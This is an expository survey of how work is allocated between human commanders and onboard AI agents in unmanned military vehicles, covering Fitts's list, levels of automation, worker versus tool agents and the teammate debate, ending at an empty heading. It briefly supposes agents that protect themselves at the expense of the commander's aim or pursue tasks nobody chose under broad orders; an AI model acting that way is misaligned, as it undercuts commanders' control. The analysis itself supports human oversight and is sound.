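# Dividing work between human commanders and onboard AI agents in unmanned military vehicles

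## The work to be divided, and the early rules for dividing it

An unmanned military vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submersible that carries no crew. In the oldest arrangement, a remote pilot watches a camera picture, works the controls over a data link and does nearly all the thinking. A newer arrangement adds an onboard agent, which is software on the vehicle that interprets its situation, makes a plan and acts on it to carry out a task. Older papers call this an artificial cognitive unit. A human commander remains in charge and may sit in a cockpit, in another vehicle or at a ground station. The commander's order may be as short as "check this road".

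Many remotely piloted aircraft have an autopilot, but this is conventional automation, which carries out a fixed sub-task, such as holding a heading, and does no planning. A simple autopilot will hold that heading even if it leads into a hillside. An onboard agent plans, so if its task is to check a road beyond the hill, it should find a path around the hill, and may then have to work out what to do if that path is closed.

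The war in Ukraine has made two kinds of drone familiar, one that a person steers by hand through its camera and one that follows a stored course to a fixed point. In *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, a German doctoral thesis on commanding unmanned aircraft from a fighter cockpit, Dudek (2025) contrasts both with manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed and unmanned vehicles carry out a mission together and the crew usually commands the unmanned ones. According to Dudek, the big American and European development programmes give a clear idea of which aircraft will fly together, but not of how they will cooperate. The unmanned aircraft might work mostly alone and consult the pilot now and then, work as the pilot's equals, or take orders as subordinates.

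The question has become pressing because the aircraft are arriving. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the US Air Force has ordered two designs of Collaborative Combat Aircraft into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. The service wants them in use around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 fighter pilots are expected to be the first to command them from the air, but it is still unclear how many aircraft each pilot will command. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, told a conference that operators already face an overwhelming mental load and that connecting the new aircraft could end up "drowning people in the data".

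### Why work moves onto the vehicle

Remote piloting depends on a fast and unbroken data link. A pilot who steers by video sees where the vehicle was a moment ago, and the pilot's correction takes more time to reach it. If the delay is long enough, the pilot keeps correcting errors that no longer exist. The problem is severe under water, where radio hardly carries. In the late 1970s Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, proposed laying a predictor display over the slow video or sonar picture. In simulation experiments, the display allowed good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

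A prediction helps when the link is slow, but not when it is lost. Dudek's most demanding mission scenario includes jamming and false satellite-navigation signals, and a remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link there has no pilot. An onboard agent can still continue its task, wait or return home. However, losing the link can still cause harm even with planning software on the vehicle, because the agent can go on executing an order that the commander would have cancelled.

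People are also scarce, and unmanned vehicles do not save any if each one needs its own pilot on the ground. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, expected battlefields with hundreds of unmanned vehicles and saw assigning several vehicles to each operator as the way to make the most of the people available. They listed the drawbacks as overreliance on the automation, a weaker grasp of the situation, and the loss of the manual skills needed when the automation fails.

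A helicopter commander also has a helicopter to run, and a soldier who looks after a robot may have a gun to operate. Chen and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Chen and Joyner in which participants searched for targets as a gunner while they managed, monitored or remotely drove a ground robot and received messages from a simulated crew. Doing several complex tasks at once overloaded them, and their performance fell. When the robot could do more for itself, they could concentrate on the difficult tasks and step in only when necessary. This is the strongest argument for an onboard agent in a teaming mission, and it holds even with a perfect data link and plenty of staff.

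The overload in that experiment is a matter of workload, the mental demand that tasks place on a person relative to what that person can supply, so the same message from an unmanned aircraft adds little to the commander's workload in level flight and a great deal during a landing. Situation awareness, the other standard measure, is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, a commander might know that a truck is in the clearing, that it blocks the landing site and that it will still be there in ten minutes. Handing work to a machine is usually meant to reduce workload, but it can also reduce awareness, because a person who plans a route by hand learns the terrain in the process.

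Engineers call the usual arrangement supervisory control. The machine runs the fast control loops, and the person sets its goals, watches it and from time to time corrects it or takes over. Chen and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan a sequence of five roles for the person:

1. planning what the machine should do, before it starts;
2. instructing it;
3. monitoring the result;
4. intervening when something goes wrong;
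5. learning from the outcome, so as to plan better next time.

Good planning and instruction reduce the need for monitoring and intervention later. A minute that a commander in a cockpit spends on a careful order before take-off may save several minutes in the air, when the commander has less time to spare.

### A helicopter and three scouts

A transport helicopter might have to carry a medical team to a landing site beyond a range of hills. Its commander sits beside the pilot, handles the radio, monitors fuel and weather, and has three small unarmed reconnaissance aircraft to send ahead to check the route. A person or a machine has to do the following work.

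| Work | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Set the goal | Decide what the helicopter crew needs to know, and by when |
| Assign vehicles | Decide which aircraft checks which stretch, and which looks at the landing site |
| Plan routes | Find a path for each aircraft within its fuel, the terrain and the permitted airspace |
| Fly | Hold the path, height and speed |
| Point sensors | Aim the camera and choose how closely to look |
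| Interpret images | Judge whether a dark shape on the road is a truck, a hut or a shadow |
| Replan | Change the plan when weather, a failure or a discovery upsets it |
| Report | Give the commander what matters, in time and in a form that takes one glance |

With three remotely piloted aircraft, pilots on the ground would do almost everything below the second row by hand. An autopilot takes over much of the flying. An onboard agent could in principle do the work in any row except the first, where it might still propose a goal for the commander to accept.

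The tasks in these rows depend on one another. Whoever interprets an image of the road also knows where the camera should look next. If the agent points the camera and the commander reads the pictures, the two must exchange a message each time another look is needed, and three aircraft require three times as many messages. The early rules allocated tasks one by one, so they did not account for these messages.

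### Fitts's list

The best-known of these rules comes from air traffic control. In 1951 a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on research for a future control system. The group had to say what part people should play in it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists four options: a fully automatic system, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and control by people with better displays and computers. To help choose among these, the group compared the abilities of people and machines.

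People, they concluded, did better at:

- sensing faint signals (on a dark night the eye can pick up the flare of a match 15 miles away);
- perceiving patterns, so that a driver recognises the same car in any light and from any angle;
- improvising, where a machine would try only the solutions that its designer had built in;
- judgement, which rests on storing experience for years and recalling the relevant part;
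- inductive reasoning, from a mass of observations to a new principle.

Machines did better at:

- speed and power (disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds even to begin an instrument recovery);
- routine work, without boredom;
- computation and deduction from fixed rules;
- holding information briefly and then erasing it completely;
- doing several things at once.

Later writers know this as Fitts's list, or as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

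On the helicopter mission, the list would give flying and route calculation to the machines, and image interpretation and replanning to the commander. Fitts and colleagues described a person as essentially a one-channel computer, able to work well on only one demanding problem at a time. By this account, a commander who is given all the hard tasks because people are good at them will have a queue of them when all three aircraft find something at the same moment.

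The list's more obvious problem is its age. Dudek notes that automation now surpasses people at many of the tasks the list reserved for them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, grade AI agents by what they can do, and their upper grades include memory, reflection, learning and generalisation, which Fitts and colleagues would have put in the human column. No machine could reason inductively in 1951, and a designer who used the list's entry on inductive reasoning to allocate image interpretation today would be relying on the limits of vacuum-tube computers.

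Fitts and colleagues qualified the comparison themselves, remarking that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. A stronger defence of the list comes from the nuclear industry, where control rooms raise the same problem. Kovesdi, in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation*, points out that specialists still regard it as a useful starting point and that standards bodies have built fuller allocation procedures on it. That seems right within limits. People still ask whether a human or a machine does a task better, but the particular answers have needed replacing every few years.

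### The decision matrix

Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, still compared people with machines but did not use fixed answers about which does a task better. Their method starts by roughly rating how well a person would do each task and how well a machine would. The two ratings place the task on a chart, and the region where it falls determines the allocation. Dudek describes the method region by region.

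Three regions hold the tasks that the person, the machine, or both would do unacceptably. If only one would, the task goes to the other, and if both would, the designer should redesign the task. The remaining regions hold tasks that either could do adequately. These go to the better performer unless there is another argument against it, and where the two are close, the designer can decide on other grounds, such as cost.

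Holding a steady height for an hour clearly goes to the machine, and deciding what the medical team needs to know goes to the commander. Reading the state of a road through thick dust may be beyond both. Unlike a list of abilities, the matrix then calls for changing the task, perhaps by sending the aircraft lower or waiting for the dust to settle. Person and machine are probably about equally good at interpreting a clear image of an empty clearing, so workload would be a good tie-breaker, and it favours the machine.

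Because the designer makes new ratings for each system, the matrix does not depend on assumptions from 1951. The ratings can still become outdated, since a software update may move a task from one region of the matrix to another, and nightfall may do the same during a single flight.

Dudek finds a more serious fault in both the list and the matrix. They assume that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. In practice, the person must then enter data into the machine and monitor what it does. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made this objection in a 2002 paper that Dudek cites. In the helicopter, for example, if the agents take over route planning, the commander has new tasks: telling the agents which valleys to avoid, checking three proposed paths, noticing when an aircraft leaves its path, and judging whether the departure is a fault or a sensible detour.

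The new work is also of a kind that people do badly. Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that people grow bored and inattentive as monitors, and that a monitor cannot take over intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, a view that the chairman of the sponsoring committee expected some readers to dispute. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) similarly describes turning an active controller into a passive monitor as a questionable choice, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the result. This concern applies to military commanders, who are held responsible in this way.

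The best defense of the method is that designers can add the new jobs, such as checking the proposed paths, to the table and allocate them too. Careful designers do something like this. But how much work the new jobs involve depends on how the agent behaves and how its display looks, which nobody knows until people can try a prototype. Designers therefore have to repeat the allocation throughout the design process, and a chart filled in at the start can only be a first guess.

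### Ten levels of automation

Under both Fitts's list and the matrix, each task goes to either a person or a machine. Much of the work on the helicopter mission could be shared, with one proposing an action and the other approving it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten ways a person and a computer might share a decision in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Each way is a level of automation, ranked by how much of the decision or action is left to the machine.

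Suppose the second reconnaissance aircraft meets low cloud in a valley and cannot see the stretch of road below. It can descend under the cloud, go around and look from the far side, pass the stretch to a neighbouring aircraft with more fuel, or leave it unchecked. The table applies the ten levels, in the wording that later became standard, to this replanning decision.

| Level | Rule | In the cloudy valley |
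|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The commander works out a new plan from the map |
| 2 | It offers all the options | All four appear on the display |
| 3 | It narrows them to a few | Two appear, after the software has removed those that need too much fuel |
| 4 | It suggests one | "Go around" appears as a recommendation |
| 5 | It carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The aircraft circles until the commander presses "accept" |
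| 6 | It allows a limited time for a veto | The aircraft turns after 15 seconds unless the commander objects |
| 7 | It acts, then informs the person | The aircraft turns and a message follows |
| 8 | It acts, and informs the person only if asked | The commander learns of the turn by asking |
| 9 | It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | A message follows if the software rates the change as important |
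| 10 | It decides everything and ignores the person | The aircraft turns, with no message and no means of objecting |

The original 1978 scale was worded a little differently at its lowest and highest levels. In Dudek's rendering, the person at level 1 does all the thinking and then gives the result to the computer to carry out, which suits a submersible better than "no help" does. At level 10, the computer does the task if it decides the task needs doing, and still informs the person when it considers that necessary.

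For a busy commander, the biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At both levels the software picks the plan and the commander can refuse it, but only at level 6 does the aircraft act without a reply. If a radio call takes up the commander's next 15 seconds, the aircraft at level 5 circles and burns fuel, while at level 6 it leaves on a plan that nobody has read. Which is worse depends on the plan. A detour around a cloud is easy to undo, but leaving the stretch unchecked may send the helicopter over ground that nobody has looked at. A designer could reasonably put these two options at different levels, although they belong to the same task.

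Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same authority and differ only in how much information reaches the commander. The single scale therefore measures both who decides and who is informed. Gao and colleagues reproduce a later grouping that treats levels 1 to 4 as no autonomy, 5 and 6 as partial autonomy and 7 to 10 as high autonomy. This grouping is convenient, but it hides the difference in information between levels 7, 8 and 9. A commander at level 7, who hears of every change, is far better placed to step in than one at level 9.

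The scale gives no rule for choosing a level. Chen and colleagues advise a setting that keeps the operator's workload challenging but manageable and leaves enough situation awareness for the task. They warn that at level 10 the person only keeps watch, which leads to complacency and error. This advice is sound, but it did not come from the scale. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, Sheridan replied to critics that he and Verplank had never meant the levels as design guidance. They had wanted to counter a popular belief at the time that a system was either automated or not. This is a fair defence of the 1978 report, but it leaves the designer of the helicopter's software without a method.

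### Four stages of a task

The scale also leaves out everything that comes before the choice of an action, as the cloud example shows. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information: acquiring it, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. A designer might set up the replanning task like this.

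| Stage | In the cloudy valley | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Collect camera images, fuel state and the positions of the other aircraft | High: the sensors need no orders |
| Analyse it | Recognise the cloud, estimate its extent, work out which options remain | Medium: the software estimates, and the commander can open the images |
| Decide | Choose among the four options | Level 5: the software picks one and the commander approves |
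| Carry it out | Fly the new path | High: agent and autopilot do it |

In another design, the software does all the analysis and shows the commander only the label "cloud". The decision stage is still at level 5. Suppose the cloud is actually smoke. In the design above, a commander who opens the image may recognise the smoke and wonder what is burning near the landing site. A commander who sees only the label approves the detour, believing that it avoids bad weather. The single scale gives both designs the same number, while the four stages show where they differ. The stages also show how a commander can keep the power to approve a plan but lose most of the means of judging it.

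Parasuraman and colleagues provided a basis for deciding what to automate and how far, which Sheridan and Verplank had not. A designer should first consider the consequences for human performance, such as workload and situation awareness, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. They put human performance first because automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, a point Dekker and Woods would press two years later. The model therefore meets the objection about new work better than Fitts's list or the matrix can, because a design has to pass a test of its effects on the person, though somebody must still carry out that test.

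Experiments support the idea that the stage matters, though not always in the way one would expect. In the dynamic control task used in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people had lower workload and better situation awareness when the machine selected among the options, although overall performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when person and machine generated the options jointly than when either did so alone, so sharing a stage may not be a safe compromise. The helicopter's software and its commander might do better if only one of them drew up the list of detours.

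It is unclear how far such results carry over to a cockpit. In a reply to a commentary by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that research should move away from constrained, artificial situations, and that models based on stages of information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Predictions from such models have often failed to match observations of real work. An operator in a real control room has colleagues, habits, procedures and a history with the equipment, and the model's four stages leave these out. Defenders of the model can still make Dudek's smaller claim that it describes a division of work more precisely than one number can, and so gives design guidelines something definite to refer to. The smoke example suggests that this precision is useful even if the model's predictions are poor.

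### A scale with the person always in charge

At every level, a person has authority and delegates some of it to a machine. Dudek considers this the decisive limit of the approach. The scale can only describe relationships in which the machine carries out well-defined tasks and the person supervises.

Gao and colleagues report a related complaint from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. A single scale from manual to automatic implies that more automation must mean less human control, an idea he considers outdated and possibly dangerous. The alternative is to rate automation and human control separately. In the helicopter mission, for example, the three aircraft might fly, navigate and aim their cameras with hardly any help while the commander keeps firm control through clear reports, fixed limits on where they may go and a recall command that works. A remotely piloted aircraft with a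 failing video link has little automation, and its pilot has little control either.

A good answer to Dudek's point is that human leadership is a requirement for military vehicles. Dudek's own design keeps the pilot in command so that the use of the unmanned aircraft stays tactically sensible and ethically defensible, and Gao and colleagues argue that even the most capable agents should leave fundamental goals and critical decisions to people. A ladder of authority is the right guide to who may authorise a detour.

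But suppose that the commander, busy with the radio, has sent all three aircraft along the route and overlooked the landing site. Software in the cockpit detects the gap and displays a warning, though nobody ordered it to check, and it leaves every decision to the commander. The ten levels don't cover this case, because they rank what a machine does with work that a person has passed to it, and here the work is still the commander's. Dudek points to systems of this kind, which stay largely in the background and draw attention to errors, and to others in which person and machine shift tasks between them as the situation changes. Before considering levels, a designer describing either kind of system has to decide whether the software is a tool that waits for instructions or a worker that knows the goal of the mission.

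## Tool or team member: the role given to the onboard agent

An onboard agent can detect that nobody has checked the landing site only if it has been given the purpose of the mission. If its only instruction is to photograph the road as far as the bridge, it has no reason to check a landing site in a clearing ten kilometres further on. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken (2008), in *Human factors in the guidance of uninhabited vehicles*, used this difference between having the mission's purpose and having only a task to work out what role an agent should have. They worked at the university of the German armed forces in Munich, where Dudek later wrote his thesis.

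The analysis starts from the work system, a concept from ergonomics that covers the people, the equipment and the job. The system receives a work objective, usually as an order from a higher authority, and produces a work result, which is a change in the physical world. It consists of an operating force and operation-supporting means. The operating force pursues the complete objective, decides what to do and which equipment to use, and has the highest authority within the system. The operation-supporting means are everything it uses, from hand tools to an autopilot, and each helps only with sub-tasks.

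On the helicopter mission, headquarters sets the objective of getting the medical team to the landing site. The commander and the pilot are the operating force. The helicopter, the radio and the three reconnaissance aircraft are supporting means, no matter how intelligent the aircraft are. An aircraft that photographs a bridge has finished its sub-task even if the medical team never arrives.

### Two places for an agent

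Traditionally, only the people in a work system could interpret a situation and plan. Once software can do this too, a designer can put it among the system's supporting means or in its operating force. Schulte and colleagues call the first kind of agent a supporting cognitive unit and the second an operating cognitive unit.

A supporting unit takes its tasks from the operating force and carries them out with little further help. In one design for a team of unmanned aircraft, each agent still decides whether to accept or refuse an order by comparing the resources the mission needs with those it has. The agents also divide the work among themselves. If no aircraft has taken on one of the mission's tasks, one of them offers to do it or asks another to. If two have taken on the same task, one proposes that the other drop it.

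Agents of this kind on the three reconnaissance aircraft would make sure that the aircraft checked every stretch of road in the order. Better cooperation would not help them find the landing site, because the commander forgot to include it in the order.

An operating unit works beside the commander and is given the whole objective, so it can check an order against the purpose of the flight and find any mismatch. It must also always direct the commander's attention to the most urgent task. Onken had earlier written that such a unit reaches the level of authority that the human operator once held alone. How much authority it has can vary widely. At one end, Schulte and colleagues describe an assistant like a harbour pilot, who advises a ship's captain all the way to the dock but never touches the rudder. At the other end is something like a second pilot, which might take full control if the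 human were incapacitated. In both cases, a person normally keeps the final say on important decisions.

The harbour pilot example shows that knowing the objective is separate from having the power to act on it. Cockpit software might understand the whole medical mission but only be able to display a warning, while an agent on one of the aircraft might know only its stretch of road but fly the aircraft without help. A designer has to decide how much each agent knows about the objective and how much power it has to act.

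### Workers, tools and the relations between them

*A Design and Description Method for Human-Autonomy Teaming Systems* (Schulte and Donath, 2018) uses the shorter names "worker" and "tool", which Dudek adopts. A worker knows and understands the objective and pursues it on its own initiative. A tool does not know the objective and acts only on a worker's instructions. People are always workers and conventional automation is always a tool, but an agent that can plan may be either.

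| Older name | Later name | On the helicopter mission |
|---|---|---|
| Operating force | Worker | The commander and the pilot, with any software that shares the whole objective |
| Operation-supporting means | Tools | The helicopter, the radio, the autopilots and the three reconnaissance aircraft |
| Operating cognitive unit | Worker agent | Cockpit software that checks the reconnaissance plan unasked |
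| Supporting cognitive unit | Tool agent | The agent on each reconnaissance aircraft |
| Supervision | Hierarchical relationship | The commander orders an aircraft to check a stretch of road |
| Co-operation | Heterarchical relationship, between actors on the same footing | The commander and the cockpit software work on the plan together |

One mission can include both kinds of agent. *Human Automation Integration*, a research summary from a group at Universität der Bundeswehr München, calls this "Dual Mode Cognitive Design". The group has built both agents that take tasks aboard unmanned aircraft and assistants that act as digital copilots.

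Supervision and partnership differ in goals as well as rank. Schulte and colleagues point out that a supervisor and a supervised machine may have different or even incompatible goals. For example, the agent on the second aircraft might turn back to protect its fuel reserve just when the commander most wants a picture of the landing site. Partners, in their sense, share an objective. By this standard, much of what armed forces call manned-unmanned teaming is supervision, because the crew gives orders to aircraft that have information only about their own tasks.

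The Munich group's later rules also limit "the same footing" by barring a worker agent from defining or questioning the objective. Taken literally, that would be a poor rule for the cockpit. If the software finds that the landing site is under water, it needs to tell the commander that the mission cannot succeed as ordered, as a good human copilot would. A more sensible reading is that the agent may report that the objective cannot be met but may not replace it.

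A capable subordinate is harder to classify under the scheme. Dudek compares the unmanned aircraft to human wingmen, who follow a flight leader and have some latitude in how they carry out orders. But a human wingman also knows the purpose of the mission. Armed forces tell subordinates the purpose of an order so that they can still act sensibly when the order no longer fits. If the second aircraft finds the bridge down, an agent that knows a helicopter is coming can ignore the bridge and look for emergency landing sites, whereas an agent that knows only "check the road" may use up its fuel looking for a ford. An agent that knows the purpose and still waits for orders may be what many commanders want, but it is neither a worker nor a tool by the strict definitions.

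### The case against an aircraft that sets its own objective

An agent that can join the operating force could in theory replace the people in it. Schulte and colleagues call a machine an "autonomous system" only if it does replace them and can also set its own objective. An aircraft that flies for ten hours without human help is therefore only semi-autonomous if a person set its objective.

They give an ethical and a pragmatic reason not to build autonomous vehicles, meaning those that choose their own objectives and are under no human authority. Such a machine might choose an objective with harmful or unforeseeable consequences for people. It is also useless, because it no longer serves anyone's work. They conclude that even a very capable vehicle should be a supporting means in a larger work system, with at least one human in the system's operating force, and that only that person may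 define the overall objective.

The ethical argument is sound but limited, because an aircraft can do plenty of harm while pursuing an objective that a person gave it. An agent ordered to get a clear picture of the landing site might fly low over a village and cause a panic, or circle so long that everyone in the district knows where the helicopter will land. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, describes a more serious case, in which a system reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them but never takes account of the civilians nearby. A ban on self-set objectives would not prevent any of these harms, because in each case the machine is pursuing a purpose it did not choose.

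The definition also does not limit how broad an objective can be. A commander could tell an aircraft to check a road, to find the helicopter a safe way through the hills, or to do whatever helps the medical team. All three orders come from a person, so none of them makes the aircraft autonomous. But under the third order, the agent might decide to look for casualties, relay radio messages or follow a suspicious truck without the commander having chosen any of these tasks.

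Agents already choose goals on a smaller scale. In the design by Schulte and colleagues, the software stores possible goals, such as avoiding a collision, and activates the ones that the situation calls for. Letting an aircraft make that choice is uncontroversial. But the broader the order, the more the outcome depends on goals that the agent picked, and at some point the person who gave the order has decided very little of it. Limits on area, time and permitted actions would prevent more harm than a rule about who issues the objective.

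If "no human authority" means that nobody could ever direct or recall the machine, the pragmatic argument is nearly true by definition, because few armies would buy such a machine. But a machine can be useful without continuous human authority. An aircraft that lost its link and decided, without orders, to keep watching the landing site would serve its commander very well. The argument rules out machines under no human authority, but these are rare. Designers more often have to plan for a machine whose commander set a vague goal hours ago and has not looked at it since.

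IEEE SMC's *Unmanned Systems Research and a Framework of Autonomous and Automated Agents*, the abstract of a talk for an engineering society, lists "self-governance in goal formulation" among the key requirements for autonomy. It adds that an autonomous agent should make none of the demands on people that automated systems make. The Munich group could accept self-set goals if "goal" here means an intermediate one, such as getting below a cloud, but they reject letting an agent set the purpose of the flight.

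Some demands from an onboard agent are useful, although a commander with three aircraft and a busy radio may understandably want a machine that makes none. When the agent asks whether to go around a cloud or leave a road unchecked, answering takes the commander a few seconds and gives them a chance to prevent a mistake.

### The vicious circle

The Munich group bases its case for worker agents on the claim that automation has developed in what Schulte and colleagues call a vicious circle. A person struggles with a task and gets a new machine to help. The machine does well, so the person gives it a larger task and the authority to carry it out. The person must then supervise a highly automated system, and the supervision begins to fail as the system grows more complex. The usual response is to add more automation, which starts the process again.

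For example, a commander in a helicopter cannot steer three unmanned aircraft, so each gets an autopilot. Setting waypoints for three autopilots takes too long, so each aircraft also gets a planning agent. The commander now has to follow three plans that change in flight, and doesn't notice when one of them no longer includes the landing site. An engineer might then propose software that approves plan changes automatically. This would remove that work, but also the commander's last regular contact with the plans.

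Better automation tends to lead to harder supervision, but not always. In the experiment by Chen and Joyner, gunners coped better when their ground robot could do more for itself. They had only one robot, however, so no extra vehicles took up the attention they saved. If a service responds to better automation by giving each commander six aircraft instead of three, the saving disappears and supervision gets harder. How often that happens depends on budgets and staffing as much as on engineering.

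The proposed solution is to add some automation alongside the commander, rather than only below. A worker agent in the cockpit, also called an associate system in this literature, would negotiate with the commander over who does what and share supervision of the aircraft. In the example, it would follow all three changing plans and warn the commander when one of them left out the landing site. The commander would then receive warnings from a single source, which would take the mission's priorities into account.

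But the associate is also a machine that the commander has to monitor, along with the three aircraft. This follows from principles that Schulte and colleagues adopt from the aviation researcher Charles Billings, under which all members of a team, human or machine, must keep each other informed, know each other's intentions and monitor each other.

How much work this adds depends mainly on what the associate is allowed to do. If it only advises, like the harbour pilot, a bad warning takes the commander time to read and dismiss. If it is allowed to take over tasks when it judges the commander to be overloaded, the commander must also keep track of which tasks it has taken, and it may wrongly take away work the commander was doing well.

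Silence from the associate is harder to deal with than a bad warning, because the screen looks the same whether the plan is fine or the associate has missed a problem. A commander who has come to rely on the associate will probably stop checking. The danger grows if the associate and the aircraft use the same image-recognition software, because both may then mistake smoke for cloud. An associate adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the aircraft it helps to supervise, so it should use different data or methods.

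Dudek developed software that criticises a pilot's orders to unmanned aircraft, points out possible problems and suggests alternatives. He tested it with German Air Force pilots in his institute's fighter simulator. Compared with software that simply proposes a solution, criticism could improve the pilots' detection of system errors, but the exchanges took longer. The study compared two forms of help with orders, so it does not directly test how a cockpit with an associate compares with one without. It does suggest that a second opinion takes up time the commander lacks. Schulte and colleagues argue from design principles and report no comparison of operators with and without a worker agent.

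The remedy adds a machine to supervise, but it may still be worth having. An advisory system that monitors three aircraft can save more attention than it requires, if it is right often enough and the service doesn't immediately use the freed attention to supervise more aircraft.

### The dispute over teammates

Many researchers go further and call such agents teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the argument over this word to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider wrote of a "symbiosis" between people and computers, which the review interprets as a partnership of equals, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend human abilities under human control. This contrast is a little oversimplified, because Licklider also expected people to set the goals and judge the results, which is roughly the Munich group's position today.

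*Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (Lou, 2025) makes the case for teaming, describing a move from passive tools to active collaborators that learn and adapt. It identifies two gaps: current research underuses AI as a genuine team member, and AI agents are difficult to align with human values and objectives. The case for treating an agent as a partner weakens as its alignment becomes less certain, because partners are supposed to share an objective. An agent may have the written objective, "medical team at the landing site by dusk", without the commander's unwritten reservations about risking the crew.

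*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* reports that Shneiderman, who wants designers to rate automation and human control separately, rejects the word "teammate" and prefers "supertool". On this view, a designer should make the machine as powerful as possible and keep a person clearly in control of it. In a 2023 paper that Wood cites as a critical view, Evans, Robbins and Bryson object to the word "collaboration" because it suggests parties of similar standing. They argue that a machine may have a lot of freedom in its methods, but people choose its ends, and those people may not be the ones who work with it. A commander who thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft as a loyal colleague may be surprised if it protects itself at the expense of a better picture because the manufacturer or the air staff set it up that way.

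Wood argues almost the reverse, that "tool" is the dangerous word. People use a hammer without wondering what it will do, but an AI system that adapts to its surroundings will never be wholly predictable, so using it the same way would be risky and perhaps negligent. Wood proposes that soldiers see themselves as handlers and the system as something like a military dog. A handler doesn't know how the dog's brain works, but learns from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. Handlers of AI systems should therefore take part in the training, try to trick the system, and stay involved when technicians repair it. They would also remain responsible for what it does.

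Wood discusses several limits of the comparison. Unlike a dog's mistake, a fault in networked software can spread to many vehicles at once. Soldiers also grow attached to machines. Wood repeats a press report of one bomb-disposal soldier who tearfully brought a robot in for repair, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. One of Wood's suggestions is to pair the handler with the program and move the program from one vehicle to the next, so the handler keeps the same partner if an aircraft is lost.

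A dog changes little from one day to the next, but a software update can change how an agent behaves overnight, and the handler's instincts would then be based on the old version. On the other hand, aircraft running the same program should behave alike, so experience with one carries over to the others, which is not true of dogs.

Wood's teammate is still a subordinate, since the handler gives the commands and decides when to let go of the leash. The Munich group would call the relationship hierarchical and the system a tool agent. Wood and Shneiderman use opposite words, but both want a person in charge who knows what the machine can and cannot do. The dispute is therefore partly about which word will make people more careful.

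Experiments have not settled whether an AI agent should be treated as a tool or a team member, partly because researchers use "team" for very different things. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, one person and one AI assistant took turns, usually with the AI recommending and the person deciding. The AI advised others in 32 of the 54 experiments and managed others in only 2. Most of these team experiments therefore used AI that Shneiderman could call a tool.

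The next largest group, with 11 experiments, is closer to a reconnaissance mission. These teams had at least three members with different roles, who shared the leadership and spoke freely to one another. In one experiment, a human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator photographed targets from the air. This arrangement is still quite different from a helicopter commander with three aircraft, because each member led part of the work and nobody was in overall command. Hughes and Habli also searched only for the phrase "human-AI team", so they would have missed studies that use only the term "manned-unmanned teaming".

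The study settings are a further weakness. According to *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026), earlier studies have overwhelmingly used chatbots with a single user, video-game characters, or a person who secretly plays the AI. Researchers can learn from these settings how people react to something they believe is a teammate, but little about whether a commander who has flown with the same software for a year checks its work more carefully or less.

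### Designing for interdependence

*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a way to design the machine without settling whether to call it a tool or a team member. The method starts from interdependence, the ways in which each party's work depends on the other's. For every task, the designer asks who could do it, how reliably, and whether anyone else could help. Help is essential when the performer cannot do the task alone, and optional when it only makes the work faster or more reliable.

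The designer might find that the agent on the aircraft can identify most objects in images but sometimes confuses smoke with cloud, which the commander can usually tell apart at a glance. Because the agent could interpret the images alone, a designer using the nuclear industry's decision matrix might assign the whole task to the machine. In coactive design, the designer treats the commander's glance as optional help and works out what the system needs to make it possible. The agent has to show the commander the image when it is unsure, the commander has to be able to correct the label, and the aircraft has to change its route in response.

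Johnson and colleagues sum up these needs as observability, predictability and directability, meaning that each party must be able to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next and influence it. The method takes a lot of work, because the designer has to examine many combinations of task and helper, and the answers change whenever the software improves. The designer can also overlook a dependency. Still, the method meets Dekker and Woods's objection to the early rules, because the designer now works mainly on the messages and checks between person and machine.

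A supporter of supertools could accept nearly all of this, because a tool that the user can observe, predict and direct is under the user's control. The remaining disagreement seems to be about initiative, and even that is smaller than it looks. A spelling checker underlines mistakes without being asked, and hardly anyone considers it a colleague. Cockpit software that flags the forgotten landing site could work in the same way, with the commander free to ignore it or switch it off, though it would need much more information about the mission than a spelling checker needs about a letter.

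## How the onboard agent turns an order into action

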